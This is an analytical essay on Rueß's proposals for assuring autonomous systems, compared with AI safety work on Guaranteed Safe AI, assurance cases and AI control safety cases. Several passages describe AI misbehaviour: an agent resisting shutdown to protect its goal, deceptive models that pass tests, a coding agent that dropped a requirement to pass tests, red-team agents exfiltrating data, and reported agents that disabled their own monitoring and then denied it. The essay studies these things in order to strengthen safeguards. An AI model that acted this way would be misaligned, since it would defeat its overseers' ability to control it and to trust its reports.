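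A proof is also only as good as its specification, just as the 737 MAX software was only as good as its requirements. In *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards*, Lorica (2026) describes a coding agent that made a database six times faster by dropping the requirement to store data. The result passed all the tests, and it could also have been proved correct against a specification that left out the same requirement. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) conclude in *The proof is in the spec* that specification becomes the bottleneck as proofs become easier to produce. Their company sells verification services, but *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician's blog Xena, is similarly cautious and advises readers to run some tests on AI-generated proof code before relying on it.

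In the battery example, an AI could prove that the booking program always replaces a failed carrier with one that accepts the weight, size and destination. The proof would be correct, but the batteries would still end up on the aircraft because the specification leaves out handling conditions. If it included them, the same kind of proof would be very useful, and it could hold for any group of members as long as they all run the verified program. Rueß was therefore too pessimistic about proving the network's rules, but his doubt still applies to the network as a whole, which includes learned components, private software and people who charge batteries.

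### Checking events as they happen

Rueß concludes that engineers have to give assurance provisionally at design time and keep updating it while the system operates. Companies already do something like this for data-protection law, but mostly with manual checklists, which he calls expensive, slow and error-prone. He wants members to record relevant events in a log, which a program then compares with the rules.

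Engineers usually write such rules in temporal logic, which adds terms like "always" and "before" to ordinary logic. One rule could require the log to contain a reading of 30% or less, taken after the last charge, before anyone loads batteries onto an aircraft. If the log records a full charge, the failed voyage, the new booking and the loading, but no reading, the program reports a violation. An investigator can then trace the violation to the booking program that dropped the handling conditions.

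In a network with many members, the log must record events in the right order, resist tampering and respect privacy. Developers have tried using blockchains to prevent tampering, but these protect an entry only once it is recorded, so they cannot correct a false reading. Secrecy rules are even harder to check, because a violation may show up only when one compares several runs of the system.

The timing of checks matters more than any of this. An auditor who reads the log after the flight may learn why the aircraft caught fire. Checking afterwards is good enough for late deliveries, excessive charges and unpaid tax, because the culprit can pay later. But harms that nobody can reverse, such as a fire, an injury, a contaminated medicine or the release of someone's medical records, have to be prevented. Child labour is also one of these harms, and since it happens in the factory, someone has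 to inspect the factory before the network gives it a contract.

Rueß does allow for monitors that check events as they occur. Such a monitor can prevent harm only if it controls the dangerous step, for example by keeping the cargo door locked until a valid reading arrives. It can block a forbidden action but cannot make a required one happen, so it will not free the ship from the canal. The network also needs a safe place to leave the batteries while the door stays locked.

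### Searching for defeaters

Logs, tests and proofs support a claim about the network only if someone can explain how they fit together. Assurance cases provide that explanation, but Rueß finds that they are at best semi-formal and take a lot of manual work to build and maintain. He wants more rigorous arguments and an automated search for defeaters, which are reasons the argument could be wrong. He draws here on *Assurance 2.0*, in which Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) compare defeaters of an argument to hazards of a machine and call for engineers to search for defeaters just as systematically.

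One kind, an undercutting defeater, means that the evidence is too weak for the claim. The other, a rebutting defeater, is evidence that the claim is false. To find weak evidence, Bloomfield and Rushby ask how likely the evidence e would be if the claim c were true, and how likely if it were false. One measure they recommend is:

(P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | not c))

Suppose the claim is that the network ships batteries safely by any route, and the evidence is 500 deliveries without a fire, all by sea. This record would be just as likely if air transport were unsafe. If the probability is 0.95 in both cases, the measure is zero and the evidence does not support the claim. If many of the deliveries had gone by air, the probability of the same record with unsafe air transport might be 0.05, and the measure would be 0.9. Bloomfield and Rushby mostly advise against putting numbers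 on these probabilities. They think that asking how likely the evidence would be if the claim were false already helps against confirmation bias, the tendency of people who build a case to see what supports it.

They require a finished case to be indefeasible, meaning that engineers have dealt with every doubt they identified and no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. Engineers may accept a small residual risk, but only knowingly.

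In *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024) treat a claim as unsupported while a doubt below it in the argument is open. If investigation confirms the doubt, the engineers have to change the argument and perhaps the system, for instance by adding a runtime monitor, unless the flaw is minor enough to accept as a residual risk. If they refute the doubt, they can keep it on record for later reviewers.

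Their example is a new electric light. An electrician argues that the light works because the bulb, switch and wiring are all in order. A critic objects that any of them could fail soon. The electrician can answer for the bulb, a long-lasting LED, but not yet for the switch and wiring. The claim therefore loses its support, and the electrician has to extend the argument to cover the future. A delivery network needs the same extension because a group that is safe today may have a different carrier tomorrow.

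In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) first judge whether an argument is logically sound, and use probabilities only to compare sound arguments. They do this because multiplying the confidence in each claim gives a number that rises when part of the argument is deleted. For example, 20 independent claims with 99% confidence each give about 82% for the whole case, and removing some of them would increase that figure. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) notes that practitioners using the framework have to set their own thresholds for how much confidence is enough.

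Work has begun on the automated search that Rueß asked for. *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, 2025) reports practical experience with language models that generate defeaters for assurance cases. A model could easily generate the question of what happens to the batteries if the carrier changes. But no search can establish that the list of doubts is complete, and Assurance 2.0 still relies on people to judge whether each step of the argument is sound. A network that regroups within minutes cannot wait for those judgements, but engineers could approve certain substitutions in advance, using the argument templates with alternative branches that Bloomfield and colleagues describe. The network could switch from ship to train on its own, but must not use the aircraft until someone has approved that branch.

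### One signed certificate

Ruess's remaining form of assurance is signed evidence for each transaction, which the recipient checks before acting. Ruess and Shankar developed a logic for this, Cyberlogic, and first presented it in 2003. They use the example of a visa, which a consulate signs and a border officer checks. A certificate for the drone's batteries would work the same way.

An inspector measures the batteries and signs the statement "batch 7 is at 30% charge" with a private key, a number that only the inspector knows. The airline applies the matching public key, which anyone may know, to the signature. If this recovers the statement, the airline knows that the inspector signed it.

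The signature proves only that the inspector made the statement. The inspector may have misread the meter, or someone may have recharged the batteries since. Cyberlogic keeps the two apart. It writes L ▷ φ for "L attests to φ", and φ does not follow from this unless L has authority over such statements. An aviation authority, K, could grant that authority to the inspector, L, and withdraw it later. Ruess and Shankar give this rule for authority that can be withdrawn:

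K ▷ (L ▷ φ(s) ∧ K ▷ notRevoked(L, t) ∧ s < t ⇒ φ(s))

In words, K stands behind a statement that L made at time s if K has also confirmed that L's authority was still valid at a later time t. To dismiss the inspector, K stops issuing these confirmations, so new certificates become useless but old ones remain valid. If the inspector signed a certificate on Monday, and K confirmed the inspector's authority on Tuesday and withdrew it on Wednesday, the certificate still satisfies the rule. That is fine if the inspector has retired, but dangerous if K found out that the inspector had never measured anything. Ruess and Shankar say that more refined rules are possible, and the second case would need one.

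Most decisions need several certificates. The members query one another and combine the answers into a proof that, for example, the airline may load the crate. Finding such a proof can be very hard, but checking one is usually quick. But the checker needs to know the rules of every member involved, and companies may want to keep theirs secret. Ruess and Shankar suggest encryption methods that might allow a proof to be checked without revealing the rules.

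Rueß reports one application in federated learning, in which several organisations train a shared model without pooling their data. Researchers used signed evidence in the style of Cyberlogic to make the participants accountable. This helps to establish that the model adequately incorporates everyone's data, and preserves evidence about fairness and reproducibility. This setting is easier than the retail network if the participants know each other and agree on the procedure beforehand.

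In 2022, Ruess doubted that the approach would scale to complex real-world systems. A year later, he and Shankar wrote that building and transmitting explicit proofs usually does not scale to large distributed applications, because the proofs can grow without limit. They were experimenting with more efficient ways to store and check the evidence. A network could also require less evidence. For example, the airline needs a recent, trustworthy reading of the batteries' charge before it loads them, but not proof of where the drone's screws came from.

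## Software assistants that learn what their users want: Ruess and the wider AI safety debate

Unlike a delivery network, which has to satisfy many parties at once, the software assistant in Rueß's remaining scenario works for one person. Finding out what that person wants is the hard part.

Ruess starts from older software assistants. One collected details from seminar organisers, wrote an announcement of next week's seminars and mailed it to a list it kept up to date, all without supervision. He doesn't count such programs as embodied systems, because their makers built them for one task and they adapt poorly. The assistant he imagines would learn its user's intentions by working with the user, and would find a way round obstacles such as a temporarily unavailable source of information. It would do taxes, plan trips, order food and control household appliances. As a robotic butler, it would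 anticipate its owner's plans and "provably act in accordance with them".

### The assistant of 2022 and the agents of 2026

Much of this now exists. An AI agent of 2026 is usually a large language model with access to tools such as a browser, a calendar and the user's files. The user names a result, the agent chooses the steps, and if one website fails it can try another. The same model can fill in a tax form and book a train. Language models achieved this versatility before cognitive architectures, where Rueß had looked for ideas on how to build such machines. Cognitive architectures are programs such as Soar that combine memory, reasoning and perception in a design inspired by human thought.

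Agents learn about their users in a more limited way than Ruess expected. They typically keep notes on preferences and past tasks without changing the underlying network. This is a problem for certification rules that cover only frozen models, because a frozen network can still act differently as the notes it reads accumulate.

The largest gap is in the support for the word "provably". Nobody can prove that a general-purpose agent acts on its user's intentions, because nobody has written those intentions down in a form that a proof could use.

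General-purpose models can now control robots as well. Developers usually report the share of tasks a robot completes, which doesn't measure how often it does something dangerous. If a household robot completes 95 of 100 errands, the five failures could be as harmless as socks left on the floor or as dangerous as a stove left on, and the robot could have carried boiling water past a toddler during one of the 95 successes. Even 100 errands without a dangerous incident would only rule out, with 95% confidence, an incident rate above about 3% per errand. At ten errands a day, a 3% rate would mean a dangerous incident every three or four days on average.

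### Goals that nobody can write down completely

People tell an embodied system only what outcome they want, and the system works out how to achieve it. But Rueß thinks it very unlikely that anyone can state that outcome completely and correctly. A footnote illustrates the problem with a line from the Spice Girls' "Wannabe".

He takes this argument from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and a leading figure in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Russell adds that a sufficiently capable machine with a fixed goal will protect its ability to reach that goal. An assistant whose only goal is to file a tax return on time has a reason to obtain extra computing power in case its own fails. Even without a wish to survive for its own sake, it also has a reason to prevent its user from switching it off before the deadline, because being switched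 off makes a late return more likely.

Russell's remedy is to leave the machine uncertain about the goal. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a position paper that Russell co-wrote, describes one version as a game in which human and machine share a reward but only the human knows what it is.

An example with made-up numbers shows why this helps. An assistant is deciding whether to book a non-refundable flight. It estimates a 70% chance that the user wants the flight, which would gain 50 points, and a 30% chance that the booking would be a mistake, which would lose 80. Booking at once is worth 0.7 × 50 − 0.3 × 80 = 11 points on average. If the assistant asks first and the user rejects a bad booking, the average rises to 0.7 × 50 = 35. An assistant that is certain the flight is worth 50 points expects to gain nothing by asking and to lose those points if the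 user says no. The uncertain assistant therefore has a reason to accept interference, provided it trusts the user's judgement.

Rueß accepts the diagnosis more fully than the proposed remedy. He suggests that machines could recognise what people intend through inverse reinforcement learning, which infers goals from behaviour. He also points out that serving one person's intentions may conflict with those of other people or with social values. For example, an assistant might please its user by hiding income from the tax office.

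He calls losing meaningful control a real risk because self-learning systems may develop unexpected behaviour, change faster than people can follow, and organise themselves into increasingly powerful groups. He gives the cautionary example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that turned abusive on social media in 2016. Microsoft simply took it offline, but Rueß expects other cases to do more lasting harm. By Russell's argument, a more capable machine might also resist being taken offline.

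### Wrong goals and deception

Rueß and alignment researchers agree up to this point, but they differ over what kind of problem it is. He treats it as a systems engineering problem, in which engineers identify what is unknown about the machine, measure it, and reduce it to a tolerable level. Many alignment researchers also worry that training may give the machine a different goal from the one its developers specified, and that the machine may conceal the difference.

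Dalrymple and colleagues separately warn that a system may fail to adopt a goal as intended even if developers specify it correctly. In the worst case, it recognises features that occur only in tests and behaves well whenever it sees them. This would undermine the measurements on which Rueß's programme depends, because 10,000 passed tests are no evidence of honesty if a deceptive assistant would pass them just as reliably.

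Rueß considers dishonesty mainly by other members of a federation or by attackers. He recommends trusting no component by default and checking every interaction. He says little about the possibility that a developer's own training could produce a deceptive system, although researchers had described it in detail by 2019.

The omission matters because Ruess wants machines to do more of the safety work, analysing their own risks and choosing countermeasures according to their own understanding of acceptable behaviour. This fits badly with the argument he takes from Russell. If the assistant has the wrong goal, its risk analysis may serve that goal too, so an engineer cannot use it as independent evidence of safety.

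### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose guaranteeing an AI's safety through three components outside the AI. A world model describes mathematically what the AI's actions would do. A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of harm, showing that the AI meets the specification in that world model. The AI does not have to be interpretable, because the guarantee comes from these components.

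For an assistant that pays its user's bills, the specification could require the account always to hold enough for the rent. The world model would include the balance, the payments due and everyone else who can spend the money. If the verifier cannot show that a proposed purchase leaves enough for the rent, the assistant is not allowed to make it. This resembles the braking system's safety envelope, except that the margin is money rather than distance.

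One objection is that the world, particularly the people in it, is too complicated to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing everything a person might do, rather than predicting what they will do, and requiring safety in every case. Suppose the account holds €2,000, the rent is €1,200, and the user's sister has a card with €500 left on its limit. The assistant may then spend up to €300. The rent is covered whatever the sister spends, but the assistant has to set aside €500 that she may never use. In a home with people, knives and hot water, the same caution could leave a robot allowed to do very little.

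They also answer that a world model can include its own chance of error. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe in the model stays safe in reality for n steps with probability at least:

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is one in 1,000, an assistant that takes 1,000 steps has a guarantee of only about 37%. Raising this to 99% requires an ε of about one in 100,000. Someone has to justify that figure with real-world evidence, which again requires measuring rare errors.

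The first of their other two replies is that an AI able to carry out dangerous plans reliably would show that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. That may be true, but the AI's knowledge could be held in a network that no one can audit. They argue more convincingly that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. A critic can point out that the sister is missing from a written model, but nobody could easily find that omission in a set of training data.

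Later research has clarified this difficulty but not removed it. Yu's survey of 163 works, *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), warns that accurate predictions alone do not make a world model safe, because errors in observation, memory, evaluation or execution can still lead to unsafe decisions and persist through later updates. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn both a predictive model and a simplified symbolic version that a program can check. It cites researchers who measured the error that such simplification introduces. Their measurements could help justify a value for ε, but the complete agent is still a proposal.

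The specification has a similar weakness. It is easier to formalise "enough for the rent" than "no harm to anyone in the house". Engineers can substitute something measurable, such as the force of a collision, but a capable planner may then find harmful actions that the measure misses. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that most approaches to AI safety need some formal statement of what the AI should do, and that AI can help to find gaps in it. Their own sketch of a household robot shows how easily gaps arise. The robot's specification forbids harm to humans, but the short description of its world model mentions only the layouts of homes, the tasks and the constraints on the robot. They say elsewhere in the paper that many world models will have to include people.

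The verifier has become much less of an obstacle since 2024, now that AI systems write long software proofs. The requirement that the world model cover every relevant future effect is still a problem. Rueß and Burton consider it impossible, and perhaps undesirable, to model everything. They expect that engineers will probably never prove unconditional safety, even if they solve every specification and verification problem, so systems will have to detect and survive errors in operation. Dalrymple and colleagues also want runtime monitoring, with a trustworthy backup that takes over if the world model proves wrong. They allow for short deployments too, after which the system stops or enters a safe mode unless it passes verification again.

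The two programmes are therefore closer than the name "Guaranteed Safe AI" suggests. They differ mainly in who holds the world model. In Rueß's design, the machine builds and revises its own model, while Guaranteed Safe AI ideally gives the verifier one that human experts have audited. The audited model is the better basis for a safety argument when the machine might have the wrong goal.

### Safety cases for frontier models

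Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, have adopted safety cases. Rueß and Burton also build their method around safety cases, but theirs mostly concern machines that may make mistakes. Some of the newer cases assume that the model may be working against its developers.

*A sketch of an AI control safety case* (Korbak, Clymer and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an imaginary company that uses an agent internally and has to argue that the agent will not smuggle out sensitive data. A red team, which plays the attacker, builds versions of the agent that try to do so in a copy of the company's working environment. The company counts how often its monitoring and other controls stop them. The argument then needs three claims: that the red team brought out the agent's full ability to steal data, that the controls work at least as well in real use as in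 the test, and that the company was cautious in extrapolating from the test to real use.

This partly answers the problem of deception. The company doesn't have to find out whether the agent is honest, because it tests the controls against an agent known to be dishonest. If the controls stop all of 300 attacks, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of similar attacks would succeed. But this estimate only covers similar attacks. A more capable agent may find an attack that the red team never thought of, or may hide its ability while the red team is measuring it.

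Dalrymple and colleagues object to relying on such tests because a red team can overlook serious failures. The practical reply is that companies already use agents for work that no one can model completely, and a limited argument is better than none. In October 2025 Anthropic published such an argument about the risk that its model Claude Opus 4 would sabotage the company's work or its safety measures, and judged the risk very low but not negligible. The outside evaluator METR agreed with that judgement but not with every step of the argument, and because the argument was written down, METR could identify the steps that need repair.

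### When an agent weakens its own monitor

Rueß and the control safety case both rely heavily on a monitor that works during operation. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, and that one of them later denied doing so.

In an assurance case, this is a defeater for the claim that controls work as well in real use as in tests. Suppose, for example, that an agent attempts something harmful in one of 1,000 tasks, and the monitor misses one in 100 such attempts. If the two are independent, harm gets through in one of 100,000 tasks. If the monitor also happens to be off during 5% of tasks, that rises to about six in 100,000. If the agent switches the monitor off in exactly the tasks where it attempts harm, harm gets through in one of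 1,000 tasks, the same rate as with no monitor.

Rueß wrote that the main challenge in runtime monitoring is to embed monitors without disturbing the system too much. In the OpenAI case, the system disturbed its monitor. He did ask for tamper-proof logs, but even a tamper-proof log contains nothing about the hours when nobody was recording.

His reliance on monitoring passes this test only if the assurance argument also covers the monitor. Engineers would have to show that the agent has no permission to change the monitor, that the monitor runs on a separate system, and that an alarm goes off if it stops sending signals. The bank that the household assistant uses could refuse payments unless it has received a recent signal from the monitor. As in Cyberlogic, the agent's own report that monitoring is on should not count as proof.

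The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that OpenAI could not tell whether the agents had done this because they followed instructions too zealously or because they tended to evade monitoring. The company had also seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off. Removing the permission may be enough if the cause is excessive zeal, but an agent that tends to evade monitoring may look for another way to do it. Until OpenAI knows the cause, a sound argument has to hold in both cases.

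### How AI safety researchers received the papers

The two papers seem to have had almost no influence on alignment research, and no alignment researcher appears to have published a detailed reply to either. Dalrymple and colleagues cite neither, although they wrote about formal specifications, verification and runtime backups two years later. They very likely knew some of the same literature, since Dalrymple's co-authors Russell and Sanjit Seshia both appear in Rueß's footnotes, and both papers cite Scenic, a programming language from Seshia's group for describing scenes to test machines in.

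One bibliography is weak evidence, and safety engineers, Rueß and Burton's main intended audience, may have used the papers more. The neglect was also partly mutual, since Rueß relies on Russell for only one argument, and Rueß and Burton mention *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an influential 2016 research agenda, only in passing in their introduction.

Some of the ideas Rueß favoured reached the AI safety debate through other researchers. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* applies Assurance 2.0 to frontier models and takes the framework directly from Bloomfield and Rushby.
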